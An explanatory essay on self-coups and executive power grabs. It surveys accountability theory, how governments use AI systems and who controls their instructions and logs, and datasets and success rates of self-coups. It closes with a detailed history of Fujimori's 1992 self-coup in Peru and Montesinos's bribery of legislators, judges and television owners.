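# Self-Coups and Executive Power Grabs Using Government AI

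## What limits an elected leader, and what government AI does

A self-coup (in Spanish, *autogolpe*) is a sudden, illegal move by a sitting leader against other institutions to gain power or stay in office. Executive aggrandizement is the gradual weakening of checks on an elected leader, mostly through formally legal steps. Both differ from an ordinary coup, in which soldiers or rivals remove the leader. No leader can carry out a self-coup or executive aggrandizement alone. Someone has to draft decrees, open opponents' tax files and guard the closed parliament, and many others have to let it happen.

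Governments now use AI for some of their work. A state AI system is one that a government owns, commissions or controls and uses in its own work. Most do routine tasks such as sorting email or summarising reports, but a leader could use the same capabilities to search for enemies or do without reluctant officials.

### Checks from outside the executive

Political scientists discuss limits on a government as forms of accountability. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines accountability as the constraints that hold in practice because a government must justify what it does and may be punished for it. The paper classifies these constraints by who applies them: vertical accountability comes from voters and political parties, horizontal accountability from legislatures, courts and oversight bodies such as ombudsmen, and diagonal accountability from the press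 and civil society. The last is called diagonal because journalists can expose misconduct but cannot punish it, so they depend on voters, judges or legislators to act on what they publish.

Each check on an elected leader has a weakness. A legislature can question ministers, withhold money, rewrite the law and, in many presidential systems, impeach the president, but only if enough members want to. A court can annul an order but cannot enforce its ruling itself, which is why Lührmann and her co-authors measure judicial oversight partly by whether governments comply with rulings. Voters can dismiss a leader in elections, but only every few years. Term limits, the constitutional caps on how long one person may hold an office, remove even a popular leader without proof of wrongdoing, but they depend on courts and election officials to reject candidates who have already served the maximum.

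The checks can also strengthen or weaken separately. Lührmann and colleagues find that during South Africa's transition from apartheid, horizontal accountability improved from 1984, diagonal accountability improved only from 1990, and vertical accountability scored high only after the 1994 elections.

Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of a democracy, whoever causes it. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term more narrowly, for damage that the state itself does to democratic institutions. She observes that open coups have declined since the Cold War while executive aggrandizement has increased. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) draws on the judgements of thousands of country experts and counts 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. One of the 44 is the United States, where, by the report's measure,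 legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year.

A legislature is especially likely to fail as a check when the leader's own party controls it. *Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal, 2006) describes how this happens in the United States. Congress passes a vaguely worded statute, the president reads it as a grant of broad power, and judges tend to defer to that reading, above all in foreign affairs. If Congress objects, it must pass a new law, and if the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress could once use a legislative veto to cancel an executive action without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court struck that power down in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Since then, a small group of loyalists in either house has been enough to protect a presidential decree, and members who expect to lose may not try to overturn it.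 Katyal's main case is the war on terror, which was unusually secret and affected many people who could not vote, so the problem is probably at its worst there.

### Checks from inside

Katyal's remedy is checks within the executive branch. Katyal cites figures showing that US agencies employed about 609,000 people in 1930 and about 2.65 million in 2004. Most of them stay on when a president leaves. A career official who thinks an order is unlawful can ask for it in writing, object to the agency's lawyers, tell a legislator, or resign. Katyal wants to strengthen these internal checks through overlapping agencies that must persuade each other, job protection for civil servants, mandatory reports to Congress, and a neutral official to settle disputes between agencies. Michaels (2015), in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, goes further and treats the civil service as part of a second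 system of checks and balances, which developed in the 1930s and 1940s and divided regulatory power among political appointees, career staff, and civil society.

The democratic argument against these internal checks is that voters choose the president, not the staff of the tax office. Elena Kagan, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2001 that only the president can bring about comprehensive and coherent change in what agencies do. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the case more bluntly, endorsing President Donald Trump's description of the bureaucracy as slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. Katyal accepts much of this argument. He thinks speed has value in a crisis and the president should be able to override internal objections. But he replies to Kagan that presidential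 control of the agencies is safe only while a legislature, usually one controlled by the opposing party, is watching. The internal checks he defends make abuse harder and leave a record of it, but they cannot stop a president determined to overrule or dismiss whoever objects.

Police and soldiers are the most important internal check on a sudden seizure of power, because a leader who orders a parliament closed needs armed people to enforce the order. US military law obliges soldiers to obey an order only if it is lawful. In practice, a junior officer may have only minutes to judge whether an order is lawful, with a superior waiting and their career at risk.

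Several scholars argue that AI that obeys the leader could remove the checks within government, because the leader would need fewer people to cooperate. Whether AI could do this depends on what the systems do, who sets their instructions, and who can read their logs (automatic records of what a system did, when, and at whose request).

### Three kinds of state AI

The first kind searches records and joins those about the same person from separate government databases, which officials call data linkage. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, has a system named ELITE, built by the data company Palantir. ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lists the system in its AI inventory. According to that entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, officers had trouble getting accurate addresses out of documents such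 as rap sheets and warrants, and the AI extracts them. The news site 404 Media described a wider use in a January 2026 article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Citing internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, it reported that the tool maps possible deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for the person's current address.

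The agency normally decides which databases such a system joins, who may search them and for what purpose. Engineers, who often work for someone else, turn those decisions into software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed US uses for which agencies had reported an origin. The agency's administrators can usually read the logs of which official looked up whom, as can a contractor that runs the system for the agency. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, have a legal right to agency records, while a court or a congressional committee has to demand them, and the person in the dossier ordinarily doesn't see them.

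Other systems score or classify people. The Canada Border Services Agency has a tool called SSAName3 that flags high-risk travellers and goods. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, reports that the tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. It therefore links records as well as ranking them, and many real systems similarly fit more than one category.

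A scoring system's instructions usually lie in the choice of what to treat as a risk, which past cases to learn from and how high a score must be before an officer acts, rather than in a written order. The agency makes or approves those choices, often with technical staff or a vendor. A small change to a threshold can alter how officers treat thousands of people without any officer receiving a new order. Any logs the agency keeps hold each person's score and the data behind it. Technical staff and auditors can inspect them, but the officer at the desk may see only that a person has been flagged. Das and colleagues found that the Canadian register rarely explains how staff learn to interpret such outputs or recognise a failure.

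Government AI can also apply criteria taken from a president's policy. One agency in the US Department of Health and Human Services uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The tools classify documents, but those documents concern people's jobs and grants. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has suggested using AI more widely to keep the government's work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". Taken at face value, his statement describes what an elected president is entitled to expect of the agencies.

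The third kind is language models and the agents built on them. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. ICE uses one to process tips that the public submits online. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model adds a summary to each tip so that an analyst has the gist before reading the details and the team can get to urgent cases sooner.

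Instructions reach a language model in layers. The company that trains the model shapes its general behaviour and sets terms of use. The agency or a contractor writes standing instructions that the model receives before every request. The official types the request, usually without seeing the other layers. The company and the government may disagree about the limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The agency, the vendor or both may hold logs of requests and answers, depending on the contract.

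An agent is a language model that can carry out a series of steps on its own using tools such as search engines, databases or email. South Korea's science ministry has an in-house team that builds agents for administrative work. Its first agent searches social media and other sources for developments in AI, and the relevant agencies receive the analysis every morning (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). A government that builds its own agents writes their standing instructions and can withhold the logs from outside companies. Those logs may be the only record of what an agent did, because no official has to watch each step. Cuts are already straining human review, which a technology official at the US Agriculture Department called "untenable" (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026).

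Citizens can learn what many of these systems are for, but very little about who controls them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field that US agencies may have to fill in for each use of AI, including its purpose, outputs, vendor and, for the riskiest uses, testing and any appeals process. Neither the guidance nor the Canadian register has a field for what instructions a system has, who may change them or who may read its logs.

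### How much AI governments use

The official US figures come from an inventory that OMB compiles from agencies' own reports. The 2025 edition, last updated on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies. Global Government Forum reports that 1,818 of these, about half, are deployed or in pilot. The rest includes projects still in development and the roughly 9 percent of listed uses that agencies have retired.

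Reports differ on how fast the number of government AI uses is growing because they start from different counts for 2024. Government Executive reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 uses, while the 69 percent rise in Brookings implies a 2024 count of about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop this was mainly because the agency had begun to report research projects it had previously left out.

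Agencies label 445 of the uses "high-impact", which means that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, by the Washington Examiner's tally. The label makes safeguards mandatory. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow", because an agency can say that its AI only informs the official who decides, and so isn't a "principal" basis for the decision. Agencies presumed 110 uses, including ELITE, to be high-impact and then determined that they were not. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

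The inventory also leaves out the parts of government where a power grab would be most dangerous. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report to it, and other agencies omit their national security systems. The number of uses listed is also a poor measure of how widely AI is used, because agencies may report common office tasks, such as drafting documents or writing code, collectively instead of one by one. Yet Ueland says that more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act gave at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

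Canada offers the nearest comparison. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Das and colleagues counted 409, with 44 percent in development and 39 percent in production. The two national totals measure slightly different things, because Canada lists systems while the United States lists uses, and Canada omits AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. About a fifth of the Canadian systems use personal information, and 86 percent serve government staff. Unlike the American inventory, Canada's includes entries from the defence department.

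## What counts as a self-coup, and how often self-coups succeed

A self-coup is an illegal act by a sitting leader against another part of the state, such as the legislature, the courts or the process that would hand power to a successor. The political scientists John Chin and Joseph Wright added in Asia Times in December 2024 that the act must be concrete and observable. A leader's private wish to rule without a parliament doesn't count, and neither does a general drift towards one-man rule.

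Chin and Wright include leaders who sponsor illegal acts by others, as well as those who act in person. Their definition can therefore cover a president who pressures officials instead of sending troops.

Scholars disagree about what else a self-coup requires. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, requires speed. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, treat coercion, or the threat of it, as a core attribute. The looser definition in the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register of coups at the University of Illinois, also covers a leader who simply assumes extraordinary powers that the constitution does not grant (reproduced in Pion-Berlin et al., 2022).

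### Ordinary coups and incumbent takeovers

The word "coup" now usually refers to an attack on a leader, but it once described acts by rulers themselves. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, trace it to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for bold acts that princes commit outside the law, supposedly for the common good. After the French Revolution, people used it for attacks on rulers as well as attacks by them, such as Napoleon III's closing of the National Assembly in 1851. Twentieth-century scholars, faced with waves of military takeovers, mostly limited it to attacks on rulers.

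An army can bring down a government by itself, but a president who attempts a self-coup needs help. Pion-Berlin and colleagues list soldiers, police, party leaders, judges and civilian supporters among the possible co-conspirators.

An incumbent takeover is any expansion of power by a sitting leader, sudden or gradual, in a democracy or an autocracy. A self-coup is therefore one kind of incumbent takeover. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) put Viktor Orbán's gradual gains in Hungary in the same category as Xi Jinping's growing authority in China. They argue that elected leaders and autocrats use similar methods, such as closing parliaments or avoiding term limits. They also argue that a long takeover can turn a democracy into an autocracy while still under way, as in Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. Goldsmith uses "incumbent takeover" more narrowly, for incremental and partly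 legal steps, and so describes takeovers and self-coups as overlapping.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts range from 31 events to 495, mainly because researchers count different things. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) departs furthest from the usual definition, reserving the word "autocoup" for cases in which leaders stay, or try to stay, in office beyond the limit that applied when they took power.

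| Source | What the researchers count | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | All incumbent takeovers | 1918–2019 | 495, by 279 leaders in 132 countries |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders | 1950–2022 | 147, plus 90 candidates that fell short |
| Zhu | Attempts to overstay a mandate, by legal or illegal means | 1945–2023 | 83 |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 |
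| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in the Cline Center's data, after recoding | 1951–2021 | 31 |

Zhu counts a leader's power grab as an autocoup only if the leader tried to extend their time in office. This ruled out 229 of the 279 leaders in Baturo and Tolstrup's data, and Zhu's own research added another 33 cases. Alberto Fujimori made the word *autogolpe* famous by closing Peru's Congress in 1992, but under Zhu's definition his autocoup came in 1993, when a new constitution let him run again.

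Zhu's definition is also broader than the others in that it includes formally legal methods. Zhu's examples include Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who won a second term in Brazil after a constitutional change and then left office on time. Few people would call that a coup of any kind. Zhu's 83 cases are thus not a stricter selection from Goldsmith's 147, and the difference between the totals does not measure how many self-coups failed a common test.

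Researchers who broadly agree on the definition still disagree about particular events. Goldsmith drew on eight earlier datasets and found no consensus even on where and when self-coups had happened. For every five events that met the criteria, roughly three more nearly did. Counts of ordinary coups also change. The Cline Center added 47 events in February 2026 after checking its list against Colpus, a coup dataset by Chin, Wright and David Carter, according to the version history at the Illinois Data Bank.

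### Success rates

Chin and Wright find that more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. The Cline Center's data support the figure for ordinary coups. They list 472 successful and 408 failed coups between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent, although they include some self-coups. Zhu finds that 64 of 83 autocoups succeeded, or 77 percent.

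Pion-Berlin and colleagues report a very different success rate for democracies: four of nine attempts. Leaders succeeded in both attempts under parliamentary democracies but in only two of seven under presidential ones. Under dictatorships, they succeeded in 18 of 21.

Much of the disagreement must be about which successes to count. If more than four-fifths of Chin and Wright's 46 attempts succeeded, their list has at least 37 successes and at most nine failures. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found four successes and five failures in democracies, so the two lists differ far more on successes than on failures. A leader who quietly gets away with an illegal attack on the opposition or an election may never meet the narrower test of coercing another branch of government.

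Researchers also differ on what counts as a failed self-coup. In 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan, then withdrew his threats after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call this a failed self-coup. Chin and Wright write that only one leader, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, has stayed in office for more than a year after a failed attempt. Bukele also stayed in office for more than a year, so they cannot have counted his as a failed attempt.

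Chin and Wright described their dataset as forthcoming. In September 2025, John Chin's profile page at Carnegie Mellon University listed the Colpus paper but no publication on self-coups, so the preliminary figures appear to be the only ones available. They are good enough to show that self-coups usually succeed, but not for fine comparisons.

Over half of the attempts in the same figures target the judiciary or the legislature, and around 40 percent aim to undermine an election or keep its winner from taking office. The rest target other members of the ruling elite or a nominal head of government. About one leader in five suspends or annuls the constitution, and about a quarter of attempts involve an emergency declaration, as Yoon Suk Yeol's did in South Korea in 2024. Attempts to evade term limits are relatively rare on this list, partly because Chin and Wright leave out those that follow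 constitutional procedure.

A third of the self-coup attempts since the Second World War took place in the latest decade. Chin and Wright suggest that this is because democracies have become less willing to punish coup leaders by withholding aid, trade or recognition, and because politics has become more centred on individual leaders, but they call for more research. There were also far more elected leaders in 2015 than in 1955, so the number of attempts alone does not show whether each leader has become more likely to attempt a self-coup.

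### The selection effect

The success rate of four in five covers only leaders who attempted a self-coup, and leaders mostly try when they expect to win. Because of this selection effect, the rate does not tell us how likely an elected leader picked at random would be to succeed.

The success rate among leaders who attempt a self-coup can be much higher than it would be if every leader who wanted one tried. As an invented example, suppose 100 leaders want to close their parliaments. Twenty have the support of the army and their party and would succeed 85 percent of the time, while the other eighty would succeed 10 percent of the time. If only the twenty try, 17 succeed, and the dataset shows a success rate of 85 percent. If all of the same 100 leaders tried, 25 would succeed, a rate of 25 percent.

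The data also exclude plans that are abandoned before they become attempts. A president who sounds out the generals, is refused and drops the idea leaves nothing for researchers to observe.

Selection cannot be the whole reason why self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups, because military plotters also choose their moment. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a study of ordinary coups, treats attempts as "self-selective rather than random" and estimates the chances of an attempt and of its success in a single statistical model. Plotters still fail about half the time. Zhu argues that self-coups succeed more often because a sitting leader already controls the state's money and has influence over its judges, legislators and security forces. The leader can also move slowly and give each step a legal form. Ordinary plotters usually have to organise in secret.

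Some leaders do gamble on bad odds, because they are about to lose office anyway. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and a president sees no chance of a deal with the legislature. Abdurrahman Wahid of Indonesia was already facing impeachment when he tried to close parliament in 2001, and Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia had just lost an election in 2016. Both failed. Zhu's breakdown by method fits this pattern: leaders who removed term limits succeeded in all ten cases, while leaders who refused to accept election results failed in all three. (Zhu's text gives one success in four for the latter, but the figures of zero and three are the ones that add up to the dataset's totals.)

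Military support most often determines whether a self-coup succeeds. In the democratic cases that Pion-Berlin and colleagues compare, the presidents who shut down other branches had military support, and all the failures except Bukele's lacked it. GIGA, a German research institute, reports that scholars generally agree a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces. Chin and Wright put more weight on parties, finding that most failures come when military and party elites desert the leader, and that open military support helps but does not always decide the outcome. Nine cases are too few to establish how much the army and parties each matter, especially since commanders may back a president because they already expect the president to win.

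Leaders whose self-coups fail seldom stay in power for long. The army removed Dumarsais Estimé of Haiti in 1950, and Balaguer kept his office after the flawed election of 1994 only by agreeing to a new one in 1996 in which he would not stand. Zhu's estimates suggest that a successful self-coup does more lasting damage to democracy than an ordinary coup. Scores on Polity V, an index of how democratic a country's institutions are, fall after an ordinary coup but typically recover within two years, while after a self-coup they are still down two years later.

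### Four disputed cases

In 2017, Bolivia's courts allowed President Evo Morales to run again despite a term limit. Chin and Wright exclude him because the courts' approval made the procedure constitutional. Zhu's definition points toward including him, because it covers leaders who press judges to reinterpret a term limit, even if the change is formally legal. In the *Forum* collection, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba offer a way to describe such cases without arguing over the word "coup". They ask whether an act removes a president or keeps one in power, and whether its means are ostensibly constitutional. By these criteria, Morales used ostensibly constitutional means to keep himself in power.

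A serious objection to excluding Morales is that a court's approval proves little if the leader controls the court. But scholars who overrule the judges need their own account of what the constitution allows, and would have to apply it to every country on the list. Excluding Morales keeps the category of self-coups small and checkable. It doesn't imply that his actions were harmless, and Chin and Wright themselves say they may have damaged democracy.

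In July 2021, Tunisia's President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, citing Article 80 of the constitution, which gave the president emergency powers against an imminent danger. Article 80 also required parliament to remain in session throughout the emergency, though his supporters saw his actions as a lawful response to a deadlocked parliament during the pandemic. The constitutional court that should have reviewed his measures did not exist because politicians had never filled its seats. Saied later moved against the judiciary as well. Chin and Wright count this as a successful self-coup, and the text of Article 80 supports their classification.

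Donald Trump's effort to stay in office after the 2020 election is the most contested of the four. Trump said fraud had robbed him of victory and kept saying so after dozens of court rulings against the claim. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, he pressed Justice Department officials to declare the vote irregular, urged state officials to reopen their counts, and lobbied Vice President Mike Pence to reject the results when Congress met to certify them on 6 January 2021. Pence refused. Trump then told a rally of supporters to fight and march to the Capitol, where a crowd broke in and interrupted the count. Congress resumed that evening and certified Joe Biden's victory early the next morning.

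Scholars who call Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election a self-coup attempt cite different acts. Chin and Wright point to the pressure on local officials and on Pence, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues base their case on the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Aurel Croissant, a political scientist quoted in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), compares Trump's effort with Yoon's declaration of martial law because both were attempts to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional duty.

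Powell and Ben Hammou object to calling 6 January a coup because scholars' definitions require an attack on the sitting leader. However, one definition in their own table also covers displacing the authority of another branch of government. Their argument concerns ordinary coups, and they suggest that "self-coup" may suit the event better.

There are better reasons for doubt. The attackers were civilians, and Trump never directly ordered the armed forces to help them. Pion-Berlin and colleagues infer his intent largely from his tweets and speeches and from how his followers understood them. The House of Representatives impeached him for inciting the attack, but the Senate acquitted him. His pressure on officials is a stronger reason to use the label, because it doesn't depend on how a crowd understood a speech. But it is still disputed whether a president who urges officials to discard an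 election result has already acted illegally or has only made a request they were free to refuse.

President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television in December 2022 that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him. Peru's constitution allowed a president to dissolve Congress only after it had voted down two cabinets, which it had not done. The army and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him the same day. Chin and Wright count this as a failed self-coup, although his defenders say he only read out a speech, and no soldier moved and no legislator lost a seat. Excluding attempts because nobody obeyed the leader would make self-coups appear to succeed even more often than they do.

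## Fujimori's self-coup in Peru, 1992

Thirty years before Castillo's failed attempt, President Alberto Fujimori also announced that he was dissolving Peru's Congress. The army enforced his order, most Peruvians approved of it, and he stayed in power for another eight years. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, then maintained the government's control of the country by bribing legislators, judges and television owners. He recorded so many of the deals that *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) could compare how much he paid each group.

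### The crisis and the quarrel with Congress

Fujimori, a former university rector without an organised party, won the presidency in 1990. Inflation that year exceeded 7,000 percent, and real wages were below 40 percent of their 1980 level. The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, was attacking mayors and police officers and taking over the areas they abandoned. The *Informe Final* of Peru's truth commission, the Comisión de la Verdad y Reconciliación, puts the most probable death toll from political violence between 1980 and 2000 at 69,280.

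In late 1991 Fujimori issued 120 laws by decree. Most concerned the economy, but Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru* describes a second group that expanded the powers of the armed forces. These decrees allowed the military to tighten restrictions on journalists, confiscate property on security grounds and try terrorism suspects in special courts, and they barred civilian courts from trying officers for human rights abuses. By early February 1992, Congress had overturned most of the security decrees.

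The deadlock covered fewer issues than Fujimori suggested. The right-wing parties had supported much of his legislation. Tax revenue had risen from just under 5 percent of national output in 1989 to more than 8 percent in 1991, while Congress was still sitting. In Mauceri's account, Fujimori and Congress clashed mainly over new powers for the army.

Meanwhile, Fujimori had been replacing police and military leaders. Within weeks of taking office he purged the police leadership, and over the next year he retired hostile commanders, including the head of the navy, and promoted sympathetic officers. Montesinos, an army captain turned lawyer, acted as his link to the armed forces and attended every meeting on defence, although he held no formal post. Early in 1992 General Nicolás de Bari Hermoza, the new head of the Joint Command, publicly endorsed all of Fujimori's decrees. The constitution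 prohibited such statements by officers, but only a few members of Congress suggested summoning him to explain. Mauceri thinks the government now felt sure of its support.

### The events of 5 April

Fujimori addressed the nation on the evening of Sunday 5 April 1992. Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022) quotes his order to "temporarily dissolve the Congress of the Republic". Peru's constitution let a president dissolve the lower house only by a set procedure and did not let him dissolve the Senate. Fujimori's decree closed both houses, gave the government the power to make laws and suspended any part of the constitution that obstructed it.

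Soldiers were already enforcing the decision. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*, troops with tanks occupied the Palace of Justice, and others took over the Congress building and went to newspapers and broadcasters. They put the heads of both chambers under house arrest and detained the journalist Gustavo Gorriti. A complaint to the Commission describes more than 100 soldiers surrounding and firing on the home of Alan García, Fujimori's predecessor, who escaped moments before they entered. The chairman of the Joint Command had signed an open arrest order, and the groups making the arrests received the names orally.

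Members of Congress rejected the dissolution and swore in Fujimori's vice president, Máximo San Román, as president on 21 April, but he never gained control of the state. In November, officers led by a retired general, Jaime Salinas Sedó, planned to reverse the self-coup by force, but the government discovered the plot and arrested them.

Fujimori began dismissing judges within days of the coup. On 9 April he removed 13 Supreme Court justices and all eight members of the constitutional tribunal, and on 23 April he removed another 130 judges and prosecutors. The government appointed 13 provisional justices to the Supreme Court. It also barred the dismissed judges from challenging their removal through *amparo*, a petition to protect constitutional rights. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights recorded this ban in a case brought by one of the dismissed Supreme Court justices.

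García's case shows how quickly this changed what a citizen could get from a court. Security forces stopped his wife from filing a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to review a detention or threatened arrest. Later, according to the complaint, one judge lost his post after granting García an *amparo*, a second lost his after ruling on the matter, and their replacement rejected the petition. Prosecuting a former president required the Senate's consent, but the newly appointed attorney general declared that requirement suspended.

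### Fujimori's reasons and his critics' answer

Fujimori blamed the insurgency, corrupt parties and a Congress that obstructed his economic programme. *Self-Coups* (Cameron, 1998) reports that he said he wanted to improve democracy by making it more direct, authentic and efficient. In polls, up to 75 percent of Peruvians approved of the self-coup, and Fujimori's approval rating stayed above 60 percent until mid-1993.

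Cameron opposed the self-coup, but in *Retrospective reflections on the April 5, 1992, Autogolpe in Peru*, he calls support for it understandable and arguably reasonable, given the violence and the state of the economy. Fujimori's defenders could soon point to results. The police captured Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path, later in 1992, and inflation fell to about 10 percent by 1995.

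These results do not show that closing Congress was necessary. Cameron believes the Shining Path was already in deep trouble and describes Guzmán's capture as a stroke of luck that seemed to justify the self-coup afterwards. The economic reforms had begun in 1990, while Congress was still open.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepted that the judiciary had problems with corruption and inefficiency, but said the government should have continued the cases against suspect judges and let them defend themselves before deciding whether to dismiss them. By removing them without hearings, Fujimori made their successors depend on him, although he had listed political influence over judges among the faults he meant to correct. Closing Congress also ended the work of committees that had helped to expose human rights violations. In July 1992, armed men took nine students and a professor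 from the dormitories of La Cantuta university, which soldiers guarded, and the ten disappeared.

### Foreign pressure and the new constitution

The Organization of American States (OAS), to which most governments of the Americas belong, demanded on 13 April that Fujimori restore democratic institutions immediately. It also sent two missions to Lima. The US secretary of state, James Baker, warned that US aid would be impossible if Peru stayed on an authoritarian course. On 18 May Fujimori promised the OAS foreign ministers that Peruvians would elect a new congress to write a constitution.

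This was a real concession, since Fujimori had first proposed only a plebiscite on his actions. But the old Congress never returned, and he set the timetable for electing its successor. APRA, García's party and one of the largest in the country, boycotted the vote on 22 November. Fujimori's alliance won 49 percent of the votes and 44 of the 80 seats. The new body also served as the legislature until July 1995, so Fujimori had the majority he had previously lacked.

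The Democratic Constituent Congress wrote a constitution that replaced the two legislative chambers with one and allowed a president to seek re-election. Voters approved it in an October 1993 referendum. The U.S. Department of State (1994) wrote that Peru had formally ended its constitutional crisis. Fujimori won a second term in 1995.

### How Montesinos kept control

Peru again had a congress, courts and private television, and any of them could have turned against the president. Montesinos used the National Intelligence Service (SIN), which he ran for Fujimori, to prevent this. The army had once discharged him for allegedly selling secrets to the United States, and in the 1980s he had worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers.

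Vladimiro Montesinos, Fujimori's de facto intelligence chief, controlled the armed forces mainly through promotions, so officers depended on him for their careers. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of them had been cadets with him, and another was his brother-in-law. He also reportedly blackmailed some officers with films that agents of the National Intelligence Service (SIN) had secretly made in a brothel.

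Controlling the courts took less money than one might expect, because Fujimori had taken away most judges' job security. In 1995 he created a class of "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73 percent of the judiciary. Montesinos could also steer sensitive lower-court cases to friendly judges.

Montesinos bought everyone else's cooperation with cash. The SIN's secret budget grew more than fiftyfold between 1990 and 2000, to about $1.5 million a month, of which he could spend $1.1 million without explaining it to anyone. Other government agencies, mainly the defence and interior ministries, passed him about $750,000 more each month. He also tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies, which helped him check whether people were keeping their deals.

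### What the bribery records show

McMillan and Zoido used transcripts of 66 of Montesinos's meetings, bribe receipts they obtained from a Peruvian journalist, congressional reports, testimony by his subordinates, and their own interviews. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos's main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

Montesinos had three reasons to film his illegal network. A tape proved that the other person had taken the money, so anyone who betrayed him would also ruin themselves. He could bring down the president with the tapes, which made it hard for Fujimori to dismiss him. He also needed to remember what he had paid the more than 1,600 people he was dealing with and what they had promised.

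The prices, in US dollars, were as follows:

| Whom he bribed | Usual monthly price | Monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes for a majority |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess | Three votes out of five in the Supreme Court |
| Owners of the three largest television channels | About $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels | Every widely watched channel |

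In 2000 Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides, two more than he needed for a majority, and five others to stay in their parties as informants. The defectors signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a written promise of loyalty. In one promise, a congressman agreed to take instructions directly from Montesinos.

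Television owners signed longer contracts. Channel 2 received $500,000 a month and agreed to let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. It could not broadcast anything about candidates for president or Congress without his written approval. No court would have enforced such a contract, so each month the channel gave him a letter of credit for the amount of the bribe as a guarantee. He destroyed the letter once the channel had done what he wanted.

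A typical television owner thus received about a hundred times as much as a typical legislator. McMillan and Zoido offer two explanations beyond the owners' greater wealth. First, the owners had more bargaining power. If one legislator asked for too much, Montesinos could buy another, but he had to buy every major channel, because any one of them could broadcast what he was paying the others to hide. Second, more was at stake with television. Citizens are the last check on a government, and each is more likely to protest if they expect others to do the same. A broadcast tells viewers about an abuse and lets them know that everybody else has heard about it too.

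They formalize the argument by letting V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of his position, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judiciary. They propose that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0, meaning that controlling the media was worth something by itself and more if he also controlled the courts, but controlling only the courts was worth nothing.

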